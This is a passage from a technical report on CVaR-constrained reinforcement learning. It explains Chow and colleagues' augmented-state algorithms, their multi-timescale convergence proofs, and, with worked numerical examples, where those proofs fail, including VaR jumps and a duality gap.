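The final s is zero or negative exactly when J ≥ ν, so this update matches the ν update from the policy gradient algorithm with a batch of one episode. The update is noisy, but errors in the critic cannot bias it directly.

The two versions also estimate slightly different quantities if the policy takes s as an input. The derivation treats the distribution of J as independent of ν, which is true for a policy that depends on x alone. If the policy also depends on s, a larger starting allowance changes its behaviour and therefore J. The SPSA estimate includes this effect, but the end-of-episode estimate does not.

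### Changes from the 2014 versions

In the single-cost problem of Chow and Ghavamzadeh's conference paper, s decreased by C instead of D. They also described an alternative with two critics. One predicted the ordinary objective cost from the original MDP, and the other predicted only the tail term, (J − ν)⁺/(1 − α), from an augmented MDP whose only nonzero cost came at the end. The policy update used the first critic's TD error plus λ times the second's.

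This arrangement has two advantages. The multiplier update becomes ν − β plus the second critic's prediction, so it can change at every step instead of staying at ν − β until the end of the episode. (The exact gradient uses the prediction at the start of the episode, but the paper's formula uses the prediction at the current state.) The second critic's target also no longer contains λ, so that critic does not have to relearn its predictions whenever λ changes.

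The 2018 paper dropped the two-critic version because the additional approximation increases the error and slows convergence. Neither paper tested it experimentally, so the objection is the authors' judgement. Later work returned to separate critics. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* estimates separate advantages for the reward and the cost.

The versions also weight the final excess in the λ update differently. The conference and journal papers multiply it by 1/(1 − γ), which is correct if the samples come from a discounted distribution over states, as their convergence theorem assumes. A longer preprint by Chow and Ghavamzadeh from July 2014 multiplies it by γᵏ, for an agent that simply runs its policy. The semi-trajectory algorithm in that preprint also updates ν and λ only at the end of each episode. In the γ = 0.9 example with β = 6, the λ gradient is then 3 − 6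 + 5 × 1.43 = 4.15, the same as the batch formula gives for one episode. The 2018 text describes the same timing, but its pseudocode changes λ at every step. The preprint's rule is easier to justify for training on ordinary episodes.

### Why the best policy depends on the cost so far

The variable s also helps the policy. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011, building on Ott's doctoral thesis, that a policy can minimise the CVaR of total cost without remembering the whole episode, as long as it knows the current state, the time step and the cost so far. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* describes how they split the problem into two levels. The outer level searches over a single number, the counterpart of ν, and for each value the inner level solves a standard MDP on an augmented state. Chow and colleagues' algorithm searches both levels at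 once.

An example shows how much the extra information can help. In the first part of an episode, the agent incurs a constraint cost of 0 with probability 0.8 or 6 with probability 0.2. It then reaches a junction that looks the same in both cases and chooses between two routes. The fast route has an objective cost of 0 and a constraint cost of 4, and the slow route has an objective cost of 10 and a constraint cost of 0. Let γ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 7.

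A policy that depends only on the current state must take the fast route with the same probability p whether the episode began with a cost of 0 or 6. The worst fifth of episodes are those that began with a cost of 6, so the CVaR is 6 + 4p, and the limit allows p to be at most 1/4. At p = 1/4, the average objective cost is 7.5. A policy that also depends on the cost so far can take the fast route after a cost of 0 and the slow route after a cost of 6. Its constraint costs are then 4 and 6, its CVaR is 6 and its average objective cost is 2.

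The value of s at the junction, which is either 4 or −2 when ν = 4, carries the necessary information. If s is 4, the fast route uses exactly the remaining allowance. If s is −2, the allowance is already exceeded, and every further unit of cost adds λ/(1 − α) to the penalty.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) applies the same reasoning to finding the policy with the best average cost among those with the lowest possible CVaR. In its example, one state has three actions. Two keep the CVaR at its optimum of 10, and one of these has a better average cost than the other. The third can bring the total cost to 20, which makes the CVaR worse. Whether an action is acceptable depends on the cost accumulated so far, so the method adds that cost to the state.

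Bäuerle and Ott's optimal policy is also deterministic: it always takes the same action in the same augmented state. Chow and colleagues say that a deterministic policy is optimal for the constrained problem too, but the junction example contradicts this. If the agent takes the fast route a quarter of the time after a cost of 6, the CVaR rises to exactly 7 and the average objective cost falls to 1.5, whereas no deterministic policy within the limit can do better than 2. This does not affect the algorithm, which learns action probabilities and chooses at random according to them.

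The simpler policy gradient algorithm, as written, uses policies that depend on x alone. A reviewer of the 2014 paper asked whether this could miss better policies that depend on the history. Chow and Ghavamzadeh replied that the augmented state covers history-dependent policies, and that they had left s out of this algorithm for simplicity and convenience of notation. The algorithm can include s without new techniques, because it only needs ∇ log μ(a | x, s; θ) for the actions taken.

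### Running a policy that uses s

A policy trained on (x, s) can't be run without the starting value of s. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) describes the extra variable as what remains of an initial budget, so an agent must know that budget to compute it. Chow and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns ν along with θ. Someone using the policy must set s = ν at the start of each episode, measure the constraint cost of every step, and update s with the same γ as in training.

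A mistake in any of these changes the risk. Suppose the policy in the junction example takes the fast route whenever s is at least 4. If s started at 12 instead of 4, it would be 12 or 6 at the junction, so the policy would always take the fast route and have a CVaR of 10, above the limit of 7. If s started at 0, the policy would always take the slow route, which would meet the limit but raise the average objective cost from 2 to 10. The need to measure costs is also a practical obstacle. A simulator reports every unsafe step, but a physical robot may have no sensor that detects unsafe steps.

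### Which deep methods keep the variable

Among the later deep methods, CVaR-CPO, which combines a CVaR constraint with a trust region, keeps an augmented state. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* also keeps one, though for a different reason. It bounds the probability of a large cost using the mean and variance of J, and the variance requires the average of J². To write J² as a sum over steps, the method tracks the accumulated discounted cost y, which starts at zero, and uses

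J² = Σₜ γᵗ ( γᵗ cₜ² + 2 yₜ cₜ )

where cₜ is the constraint cost of step t. For costs of 2, 0 and 3 with γ = 1, the three terms are 4, 0 and 9 + 2 × 2 × 3 = 21, which add up to 25 = 5². The state then includes y and γᵗ as separate inputs. Given ν, these contain the same information as s, because s = (ν − y)/γᵗ. Keeping them separate avoids the very large numbers that division by γᵗ produces, and the policy no longer needs a learned ν at the start of an episode. It still needs a running measurement of cost.

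Sauté RL, a method for limiting cost in every episode instead of in the tail, updates its extra state variable in nearly the same way as Chow and colleagues, including the division by γ. The variable starts from the full cost limit, so there is no VaR to learn.

Three other methods drop the variable, so their policies and critics depend only on the ordinary state. CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO, TRC adds one to a trust-region method, and WCSAC adds one to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience. Dropping the variable makes it easier to build on existing code, and the trained policy can run without a cost sensor. The disadvantage is that, in the junction example, the agent behaves the same way whether it has already incurred a cost of 0 or 6. A critic that learns the whole distribution of future cost does not remove this problem, because the future costs at the junction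 are the same in both cases. Dropping s does less harm when the observations reveal something about the past, for example when a robot that has hit an obstacle is visibly off course.

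## How convergence is proved with updates at different speeds

Chow and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for each of their two types of algorithm. Theorem 7 shows that, under the assumptions below, the policy parameters θ in the policy gradient algorithm converge almost surely (with probability one over the random episodes) to a locally optimal policy for the CVaR-constrained problem as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Theorem 12 shows the same for the actor-critic algorithms, with extra conditions on the critic and on how the agent collects its data.

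A locally optimal policy is only the best among nearby policies that meet the CVaR limit. A very different policy may be much better, and two runs may converge to different policies. The theorems are also asymptotic. They give no rate of convergence and no bound on the CVaR of the policies that the agent uses during training, so a run that stops after finitely many rounds may return a policy that exceeds the limit. Rates exist for simpler schemes. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2020) showed that the mean squared error of a scheme with two speeds can shrink in proportion to 1/k^(2/3) after k updates. At that rate, halving the typical error takes eight times as many updates.

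### Noisy updates that follow a differential equation

Both proofs use stochastic approximation, the theory of updates of the form

x ← x + a(n) [ h(x) + noise ]

Here a(n) is the step size of the nth update, h(x) is the average direction of movement at x, and the noise has an expected value of zero given everything that has happened so far.

The simplest case is estimating an average. The ten-cost policy from the earlier sections has a mean cost of 3.1. After each episode, suppose that the estimate x moves a fraction a(n) of the way towards the observed cost J. The average direction is then h(x) = 3.1 − x, and the noise is J − 3.1. When the steps are small, x hardly changes over a hundred episodes, and most of the noise in those episodes cancels out. The path of x therefore stays close to a solution of the ordinary differential equation (ODE)

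dx/dt = 3.1 − x

where the nth update advances the time t by a(n). Every solution approaches 3.1, and so does the estimate. This approach, known as the ODE method, replaces a question about a random algorithm with a question about where a deterministic equation settles.

The method only works if the step sizes shrink at a suitable pace. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, gives the standard requirements, the Robbins–Monro conditions:

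Σ a(n) = ∞ and Σ a(n)² < ∞

The sum of the step sizes is how long the ODE runs, so it must be infinite for the solution to reach its resting point. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total time is only 1, and an estimate that started at 100 would end up at about 31 on average, even after infinitely many episodes. Keeping the sum of the squared step sizes finite limits the noise, because each update adds variance in proportion to a(n)². With a constant step of 0.1, the sum of squares is infinite, and the estimate would keep fluctuating around 3.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A step size of 1/n meets both conditions, and in this example it gives the ordinary running average.

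### Fast and slow variables

Now suppose that two variables depend on each other:

x ← x + a(n) [ h(x, y) + noise ]

y ← y + b(n) [ g(x, y) + noise ]

and that b(n)/a(n) goes to zero, so that y moves more and more slowly relative to x. The y update is the same as a step of size a(n) multiplied by the factor b(n)/a(n), which vanishes. Measured in x's time, y therefore stands still in the limit, and the analysis of x can treat y as a constant. Suppose that for each fixed y, the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) settles at a single point x*(y). By the time y has moved noticeably, x has had a very long time to settle, so the analysis of y can replace x with x*(y):

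dy/dt = g(x*(y), y)

If this equation settles at y*, then the pair (x, y) converges almost surely to (x*(y*), y*). Borkar calls the slow variable quasi-static and the fast one quasi-equilibrated. He also notes that the standard result assumes a unique resting point at each level, an assumption that fails when one of the updates is gradient descent on a non-convex function.

The alternative is to solve the CVaR problem with nested loops, training the policy to convergence for each value of λ and re-estimating the VaR after every policy change during that training. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) presents different step sizes as a way to get the same effect while running the loops at the same time. *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation* (2004) compares the effect to fixing the slow variable and running the fast iteration forever.

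Chow and colleagues update three or four variables instead of two, and apply the two-speed result one level at a time. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb, Ganesh and Bhatnagar, 2021) later gave sufficient conditions for convergence with any number of speeds.

### The order of the updates and a schedule

The actor-critic algorithms update the critic fastest, then ν, then θ, then λ. The policy gradient algorithm has no critic but otherwise uses the same order. The step sizes (ζ₄ for the critic, ζ₃ for ν, ζ₂ for θ and ζ₁ for λ) must each meet the Robbins–Monro conditions, and the ratios ζ₃/ζ₄, ζ₂/ζ₃ and ζ₁/ζ₂ must go to zero.

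The critic updates fastest because the updates of ν and θ use its predictions. Once ν has settled, H equals the CVaR of the current policy, so the θ update moves downhill on E[G] + λ(CVaR − β), the Lagrangian of the constrained problem. The multiplier must update slowest because L is linear in λ. If the policy were fixed, λ would rise to its ceiling whenever H was above β and fall to zero whenever H was below it. Updating λ slowly gives the policy time to respond to each change in the penalty.

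Chow and colleagues do not specify a schedule. Powers of k, the number of the round or step, are one choice that meets the conditions:

| Variable | Step size | Step at k = 1,000 | Step at k = 1,000,000 | Sum of the first million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | k^(−0.55) | 0.022 | 0.00050 | 1,112 |
| ν | k^(−0.7) | 0.0079 | 0.000063 | 208 |
| θ | k^(−0.85) | 0.0028 | 0.0000079 | 47 |
| λ | 1/k | 0.0010 | 0.0000010 | 14 |

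Step sizes satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions if their decay exponents are above 0.5 and at most 1. If the exponents differ, the ratio of each step size to the next faster one goes to zero. Here each ratio is k^(−0.15), so even after a million updates each step size is only about eight times the next slower one.

The conditions don't restrict the constant factors in the step sizes. Suppose the CVaR stays 3 above the limit and the policy will only respond once λ reaches 50. Starting from zero, λ would need almost ten million rounds with a step size of 1/k but only three with 10/k, although both schedules satisfy the theorem's conditions.

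### The other assumptions

The MDP must have finitely many states and actions and bounded step costs, and every episode must end within some fixed number of steps T under every policy. There are then only finitely many possible episodes, so every expectation in the proof is a finite sum, and every total cost lies in a known range.

The probability of each action must be differentiable in θ, and its gradient must be Lipschitz, meaning that changing θ changes the gradient by at most a fixed multiple of the change in θ. A softmax policy with linear scores meets this requirement. In the actor-critic algorithms, the requirement applies to policies that also take the remaining allowance s as an input.

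At least one policy must stay strictly below the cost limit, because otherwise a finite multiplier may not exist. For example, suppose a single number p between 0 and 1 controls the policy, E[G] = −p, and the CVaR exceeds the limit by p². Only p = 0 meets the limit. For any λ above 1/2, the Lagrangian −p + λp² is lowest at p = 1/(2λ), which is above zero. The policy therefore violates the limit at every finite λ, and λ grows without bound.

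The last assumption concerns the projections, which keep θ, ν and λ inside bounded sets. The ODE approximation is valid only if the variables stay bounded, and according to *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), proving this is widely considered challenging. The projections guarantee boundedness, but they also add points where the algorithm can get stuck, because a variable can stop at the edge of its set while its gradient still points outwards.

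### The proof for the policy gradient algorithm

The introduction to the proof of Theorem 7 lists four steps, but the proof has five. Each of the three convergence steps uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along a solution of the differential equation until the solution reaches a resting point. If such a quantity exists and cannot fall forever, the solution must settle.

**Convergence of ν.** With θ and λ fixed, the ν update is noisy descent on L. The noise is the difference between the share of sampled episodes that cost at least ν and the true probability. It has mean zero and variance at most 4(λ_max/(1−α))², which is 40 billion when λ_max = 5,000 and α = 0.95. Any finite bound is enough for a theorem about the limit, but one this large would be of little use for predicting how long training takes.

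When costs are discrete, L has kinks in ν, and at a kink a range of slopes is valid. The proof therefore replaces the ODE with a differential inclusion, which only requires the speed of ν to lie within a given set at each moment. On the ten costs with λ = 2 and α = 0.8, ν rises from 0 to 1 at speed 6, then to 2 at speed 4, to 3 at speed 2 and to 4 at speed 1. At exactly 4, any speed from 0 to 1 is valid. Between 4 and 8 the speed is zero, and between 8 and 10 it is −1, so a value that starts too high comes back down.

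The Lyapunov function is L(ν, θ, λ) − L(ν*, θ, λ), where ν* is a minimiser of L for the current θ and λ. Away from the edges of the permitted range, L falls at a rate equal to the square of its slope in ν. As ν rises from 0 to 4 in the example, H falls from 15.5 to 9 and L falls by 13. L is convex in ν, so every local minimum is a global one, and ν converges to a minimiser. The later steps treat this minimiser as a single value ν*(θ) that varies smoothly with the policy, although in the example every value from 4 to 8 is a minimiser.

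**Convergence of θ.** The proof now holds λ fixed and replaces ν with ν*(θ). The difference between the sampled gradient and the true one has two parts. One is sampling noise with an average of zero. The other comes from the gap between the current ν and ν*(θ), which vanishes because ν moves faster. What remains is

dθ/dt = −∇θ L(ν*(θ), θ, λ)

with the projection applied at the edge of the permitted set. The Lagrangian itself now serves as the Lyapunov function, measured relative to its value at a local minimum θ*. Inside the set, L falls at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient. At the edge, the projection removes the part of the movement that points outwards, and the proof shows that L still cannot rise. It follows that a solution that starts close enough to θ* converges to θ*.

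So far, ν* minimises L for a given policy and θ* is a resting point of the policy's equation. Chow and colleagues argue by contradiction that the pair (θ*, ν*) is a local minimum of L. If it were not, some nearby pair would have a strictly lower value of L. A solution starting from that pair would converge to (θ*, ν*), so L would have to rise along the way, but L cannot rise along a solution. The argument depends on the solution from the nearby pair ending at the same θ*.

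**Convergence of λ.** By now θ and ν have settled at values θ*(λ) and ν*(λ) that depend only on the multiplier, and L*(λ) is the value of the Lagrangian there. The proof must show that the λ update climbs L*, even though the update uses only the direct effect of λ on L, which is H − β, and ignores how a change in λ shifts the settled policy. The envelope theorem shows that the slope of L* is just H − β, because at a minimum a small shift in θ or ν has no first-order effect on L. Chow and colleagues also show that L* changes by at most 3D_max/((1−α)(1−γ)) per unit of λ, where D_max is the largest constraint cost of one step. L* therefore has a slope at almost every λ, and the total change in L* is the integral of that slope.

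The junction example from the previous section makes this concrete. A policy that takes the fast route with probability p, regardless of the cost so far, has an average objective cost of 10(1 − p) and a CVaR of 6 + 4p, and the limit is 7. The Lagrangian with ν settled is

L = 10(1 − p) + λ(4p − 1)

When λ is below 2.5, L is lowest at p = 1, so L* = 3λ. When λ is above 2.5, L is lowest at p = 0, so L* = 10 − λ. λ changes at a rate equal to the CVaR minus the limit, which is 10 − 7 = 3 in the first case and 6 − 7 = −1 in the second. These rates are the slopes of L*, so from either side λ moves to 2.5, where L* has its maximum of 7.5. This is the average objective cost at p = 1/4, the lowest that any policy of this kind can achieve within the limit.

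In the example, if λ starts at zero, the settled policy always takes the fast route, with a CVaR of 10, until λ reaches 2.5. It then jumps from p = 1 to p = 0, but the proof assumes that θ*(λ) varies continuously.

The last step of the proof considers the value λ* to which the multiplier converges. Suppose first that λ* is below the ceiling λ_max. If H were above β, λ would still be rising, and if H were below β and λ* were positive, λ would still be falling. So H is at most β, and λ*(H − β) is zero. Since (ν*, θ*) is also a local minimum, (ν*, θ*, λ*) is a local saddle point, so its policy is locally optimal.

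The argument fails if λ* equals λ_max and H is still above β. The projection then cancels every increase in λ, so λ stays at λ_max even though the policy violates the constraint. Chow and colleagues call this a spurious fixed point, and their algorithm doubles λ_max to escape it. They reason that λ* must be finite if the problem has a solution, so a large enough λ_max removes the spurious point.

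### The proof for the actor-critic algorithms

The proof of Theorem 12 follows the same pattern, with the critic as an additional, fastest level. With ν, θ and λ fixed, the critic's weights v follow the equation

dv/dt = b − Av

where A is a matrix and b a vector, both of them averages over the states that the agent samples. Chow and colleagues assume that the critic's features are linearly independent and that no combination of them gives the same value in every state. Every eigenvalue of A then has a positive real part, so v converges to the unique solution of Av = b.

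The algorithm doesn't project v onto a bounded set, so the proof must show in another way that v stays bounded. Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the updates stay bounded if a related ODE is stable at the origin. For the critic, this ODE is dv/dt = −Av, because b is negligible when v is very large. Its solutions all shrink to zero, so the origin is stable.

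A linear critic can be a poor approximation even when v converges, so Theorem 12 also assumes that the critic's error ε goes to zero during training. This error is the largest amount by which the critic's predictions violate the Bellman equation in any state. The true value can differ from the prediction by up to ε/(1−γ), which is 50ε when γ = 0.98. The bound on the resulting error in the policy gradient is much larger. It is ε(1+γ)/(1−γ)², or 4,950ε at the same γ, multiplied by the largest gradient of log μ. If ε does not go to zero, the proof still shows that θ converges, but to a resting point of the approximate gradient, which may not be a locally optimal policy.

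The theorem also requires the agent to sample states from the discounted occupation measure, a distribution that gives less weight to later steps. One way to do this is to run the policy from the start for k steps, where k is drawn with probability (1−γ)γᵏ, and use only the last state. With γ = 0.98, each sample takes 49 steps on average. Most implementations use every step of every episode, which the theorem does not cover. Chow and colleagues list a proof for that case as future work, and in 2018 they knew of no rigorous convergence analysis for any discounted actor-critic method of this kind under ordinary sampling.

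The remaining conditions apply only to the SPSA version, which estimates the slope in ν from two of the critic's predictions. The perturbation Δ must go to zero for the estimate to approach the true slope, but slowly enough not to magnify the noise and the critic's error too much. The theorem therefore also requires ε/Δ to go to zero and assumes that the difference between the two predictions is bounded.

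The stated noise condition requires the sum of (ζ₂/Δ)² to be finite, but the proof uses the sum of (ζ₃/Δ)², which is larger because ν moves faster than θ. With the schedule in the table and Δ = k^(−0.3), only the first sum is finite. With Δ = k^(−0.1), both are finite, but the critic's error must then shrink faster than k^(−0.1).

The semi-trajectory version needs none of the conditions on Δ. It updates ν the same way as the policy gradient algorithm with a batch of one episode, so the proof can reuse the first step of Theorem 7 almost unchanged.

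## Where the convergence guarantee is weak, and stronger results since

Several steps in Chow and colleagues' proof fail in general, and a problem with a single decision, made up for this report, shows where. A risky action has an objective cost of 0 and a constraint cost that is 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. A safe action has an objective cost of 1 and no constraint cost. The confidence level α is 0.9, the limit β is 5, and p is the probability that the policy picks the risky action.

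The example meets the theorem's assumptions on the problem. Episodes are short, costs are bounded, a softmax makes p a smooth function of θ, and the policy that always plays safe is strictly below the limit. An episode costs 10 with probability 0.2p, and the CVaR averages the worst tenth of episodes. It is therefore 10 × 0.2p/0.1 = 20p until the costly episodes fill the tail at p = 0.5, and 10 from there on:

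CVaR = 10 · min(1, 2p)

| p | Probability that J = 10 | VaR | CVaR | E[G] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 10 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The best policy within the limit has p = 0.25 and an average objective cost of 0.75. For any ν from 0 to 10, the Lagrangian is

L = 1 − p + λ ( 20p + ν(1 − 2p) − 5 )

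### The VaR jumps

The proof treats the settled ν as a function ν*(θ) of the policy and states that it is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in θ can change it only slightly. The theorem on two update speeds needs this property. Chow and colleagues infer the property from the fact that the slope of L in ν varies smoothly with θ. In the example, the slope between ν = 0 and ν = 10 is λ(1 − 2p), which does vary smoothly, but ν* jumps from 0 to 10 when p rises past 0.5 and the slope changes sign.

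Such jumps are normal under the paper's assumptions, because they imply that J can take only finitely many values. The VaR is always one of those values, so it either stays constant or jumps as θ changes.

The jumps alone are probably a limited problem. Once ν has settled, L is continuous at p = 0.5 but has a kink there, where its slope in p changes from 20λ − 1 to −1. If λ is above 0.05, the kink is a peak, and gradient descent moves away from it on both sides. Minimising over ν generally produces kinks that bend this way. A repaired proof might replace the policy's differential equation with a differential inclusion, as Chow and colleagues do for ν.

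### A multiplier that grows without effect

The flat part of the CVaR curve above p = 0.5 does more harm. The slope of L in p is

−1 + 2λ(10 − ν)

If λ starts at zero, the objective alone moves the policy towards p = 1, where one episode in five costs 10. Once λ is positive, ν rises to 10, because the share of episodes that cost more than ν is larger than the tail share of one in ten. With ν at 10, the penalty gradient vanishes, as it did in the earlier time-out example, and the slope in p is −1 for every value of λ. The CVaR stays 5 above the limit, and λ keeps rising.

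Chow and colleagues argue that a large enough λ_max removes any spurious fixed point, which should rule out this outcome whenever the problem has a solution. The example has a solution, but p = 1 and ν = 10 is a local minimum of L at every λ, so neither doubling λ_max from 5,000 to 10,000 nor any later doubling changes the policy. The loop that doubles λ_max never ends, so the algorithm at least doesn't return the unsafe policy as a finished result.

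A real run might escape the trap because its ν fluctuates slightly around 10, and when λ is large, even a small dip below 10 strongly penalizes the risky action. But the theorem's step sizes shrink to zero, so these fluctuations fade over time. The trap also requires the worst possible cost to have a probability above 1−α. That can easily happen with failure costs of 0 or 1, or when a time-out caps the cost, but not when the cost varies continuously.

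### The duality gap

Getting stuck in a local minimum is a familiar problem with gradient descent, and a better optimiser might avoid it. Even a perfect one would not find p = 0.25 here. For each λ, the lowest value of L over all p and ν is at one of the two extremes:

- at p = 0 (with ν = 0), L = 1 − 5λ
- at p = 1 (with ν = 10), L = 5λ

The smaller of the two values is largest at λ = 0.1, where both equal 0.5. For any λ, the minimum of L is a lower bound on the objective cost of every policy within the limit, and 0.5 is the best such bound. The true optimum is 0.75, so the duality gap is 0.25. The junction example in the previous section had no duality gap. Its CVaR was 6 + 4p, which is linear in p, and its best Lagrangian value of 7.5 was also the lowest cost within the limit.

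At λ = 0.1, L is minimised at p = 0 and p = 1, where the CVaRs are 0 and 10, so neither equals the limit of 5. At p = 0.25, L is 0.75, well above the minimum.

The theorem guarantees only a local saddle point, and the example has one at λ = 0.05, ν = 0 and p = 0.25. At these values of λ and ν, L equals 0.75 for every p. At p = 0.25, changing λ does not affect L because the CVaR is exactly at its limit of 5. But an algorithm that updates λ more slowly than the policy does not stay at this point. A policy that starts below p = 0.5 falls to p = 0 when λ is slightly above 0.05 and rises to p = 1 when λ is slightly below it. In the limiting case that the proof considers, the policy settles completely at each λ. From a cautious start, it settles at p = 0, and λ falls because the CVaR is below its limit. Once λ drops below 0.05, the policy moves to p = 1 and gets stuck.

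The settled value of L drops from 0.75 to 0.25 during that move. In the proof, the settled value L*(λ) can change at most in proportion to the change in λ. This holds for the lowest value of L over all policies, but the algorithm follows a local minimum, which can disappear as λ changes.

### Why the order of minimisation matters

The gap arises because CVaR behaves differently when a policy changes than when a portfolio changes. Changing a portfolio alters the loss in each scenario and leaves the probabilities of the scenarios alone, and CVaR is convex in that kind of change. A policy changes the probabilities of episodes whose costs are fixed. For a fixed ν,

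H = E[ ν + (J − ν)⁺/(1 − α) ]

is an ordinary average over episodes, so it is linear in their probabilities. The CVaR is the minimum of these linear functions over ν, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. An upper limit on a concave function can allow two distributions and forbid a mixture of them, so the theory that rules out duality gaps for convex problems does not apply.

The gap disappears if ν stays fixed while the algorithm chooses λ and the policy. In the example, the constraint for a fixed ν is 20p + ν(1 − 2p) ≤ 5, which is linear in p:

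| Fixed ν | Largest allowed p | E[G] | Multiplier that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| above 5 | none | – | – |

In each row with an allowed p, the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best E[G]. Choosing the best ν last therefore gives the true optimum, 0.75 at ν = 0. The original algorithms minimise over ν and the policy first and maximise over λ last, and the best value in that order is 0.5.

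The same reasoning applies to longer episodes. For a fixed ν, the augmented state turns the CVaR constraint into a mean-cost constraint, because the excess (J − ν)⁺ becomes a cost at the last step. Ordinary constrained MDPs have no duality gap if policies can randomise and at least one policy is strictly within the limit. With a small, known model, one could solve a linear program for each value that J can take and keep the best result, because the optimal ν can always be one of those values. But long episodes have too many possible values of J for this to be practical.

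### Mixing a neutral and a cautious policy

In their stopping experiment, Chow and colleagues found that the constrained policies ended up below the limit instead of at it, which they attribute to local optimality. As a remedy, they suggest combining the risk-neutral policy with the cautious one. They argue that, because the expectation and the CVaR are both convex, some combination always matches the limit exactly and has a lower cost than the cautious policy.

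The conclusion is right for one kind of combination, but not for the reason given. Suppose the agent picks a policy at random at the start of each episode, the neutral one with probability w and the cautious one otherwise, and follows it until the end. The CVaR changes continuously with w, from below the limit at w = 0 to above it at w = 1, so some w meets the limit exactly. The average objective cost is a weighted average of the two policies' costs, so it is lower than the cautious policy's. In the two-action example, w = 0.25 works.

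Choosing between the two policies by a coin flip mixes their cost distributions. CVaR is concave in such mixtures, so the mixture's CVaR is at least the weighted average of the two policies' CVaRs. Convexity would apply if the agent incurred a weighted average of both policies' costs in every episode, like an investor who holds two assets. In the example, the neutral policy has a CVaR of 10 and the cautious one has 0. Convexity would imply that a half-and-half mixture has a CVaR of at most 5, which is within the limit, but its CVaR is actually 10. Anyone using this remedy therefore has to estimate the CVaR of the mixture itself.

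Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in every state is even riskier. If one policy always turns left and the other always turns right, the averaged policy can take routes that neither would take, and these may cost more than either policy's own routes. The CVaR still varies continuously with the averaging weight, so some weight makes it equal to the limit, but the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to have a lower objective cost.

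### Stationary points and local minima

The argument by contradiction that (θ*, ν*) is a local minimum of L assumes that a solution starting from a nearby pair with lower L returns to (θ*, ν*), but it may end somewhere else. In the two-action example at λ = 0.1, the point p = 0.5 and ν = 5 is stationary, because the slope in p is −1 + 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 0 and the slope in ν is 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 0. L is 1 at this point and 0.98 at the nearby point p = 0.6 and ν = 6. From the nearby point, both variables keep rising until p = 1 and ν = 10, where L is 0.5, so the solution never returns to the stationary point and the contradiction does not arise. The proof is also circular here, because it establishes convergence to θ* only for starts near a θ* that it already assumes is a local minimum.

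Random noise usually pushes gradient descent off points like this one, so an algorithm is unlikely to stop there. A proof that relies on this would need an additional assumption about the noise. Without it, the argument supports only the claim that if the updates converge and λ settles below its ceiling, the policy meets the CVaR limit and no small change in θ or ν lowers L to first order.

### The sampling that the theorem assumes

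The actor-critic theorem does not cover the usual practice of weighting every step of an episode equally. It assumes the discounted occupation measure, which gives step k a weight proportional to γᵏ. With γ = 0.98, a decision at step 100 should have about 0.13 times the weight of the first decision. With equal weighting, the updates generally do not follow the gradient of L. Chow and colleagues' batch algorithm avoids the problem because it uses the discounted total cost of whole episodes.

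The sampling that the theorem requires would be very inefficient for the tail. Suppose that every episode lasts 100 steps. A sample falls on the terminal state at the end of the episode with probability 0.02 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about one in 380. At α = 0.95, only one episode in 20 ends with a cost above the VaR. About one sample in 7,500 would therefore contribute a tail cost to the multiplier's update, with a weight of 1/((1 − α)(1 − γ)) = 1,000.

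*Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) proves a convergence rate for limits on average cost, using data collected by running the policy. The algorithms use a linear critic, and both the objective and the constraints are long-run averages per step. The number of samples needed to bring the squared length of the Lagrangian's gradient below ε grows as ε^(−2.5), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the gradient's length takes about 32 times as many samples. This matches the rate in an earlier analysis of an unconstrained two-timescale actor-critic, so adding constraints and a third timescale did not worsen it.

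Panda and Bhatnagar also tested the algorithms on three Safety Gym tasks (SafetyPointGoal1, SafetyCarGoal1 and SafetyPointPush1). Their natural-gradient version, which rescales each policy step according to how strongly it changes the action probabilities, performed best on all three. Every algorithm met the average-cost limit.

The result does not apply directly to the CVaR algorithms. It covers neither a VaR variable nor a cost that arrives only at the end of an episode, and it guarantees convergence only to a stationary point, which may not be a local optimum. Panda and Bhatnagar cite one stronger result, by Zeng and colleagues in 2022, in which a natural actor-critic converges to the global optimum of a discounted constrained MDP. That analysis assumes a table with a separate entry for each state. In principle, it could apply to the CVaR problem for a fixed ν only if the augmented state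 space were small enough for a table.

### Spectral risk measures

Some later methods split the problem into an outer problem over the risk variables and an inner one over the policy, as the duality gap suggests. They use spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of percentiles with larger weights on worse outcomes. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to every percentile in the tail and none to the rest.

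*Beyond CVaR* (2025) maximises a spectral risk measure of reward, without a constraint. A function h plays the role that the single number ν plays for CVaR. The inner step holds h fixed and maximises the average of h applied to the total reward, and the paper analyses the convergence of this step to an optimal policy. Because h depends on the total for the whole episode, the agent's state also includes the reward so far and the current discount factor. The optimal policy here is deterministic, but deterministic policies would no longer be enough with a constraint, as the optimum at p = 0.25 in the two-action example shows.

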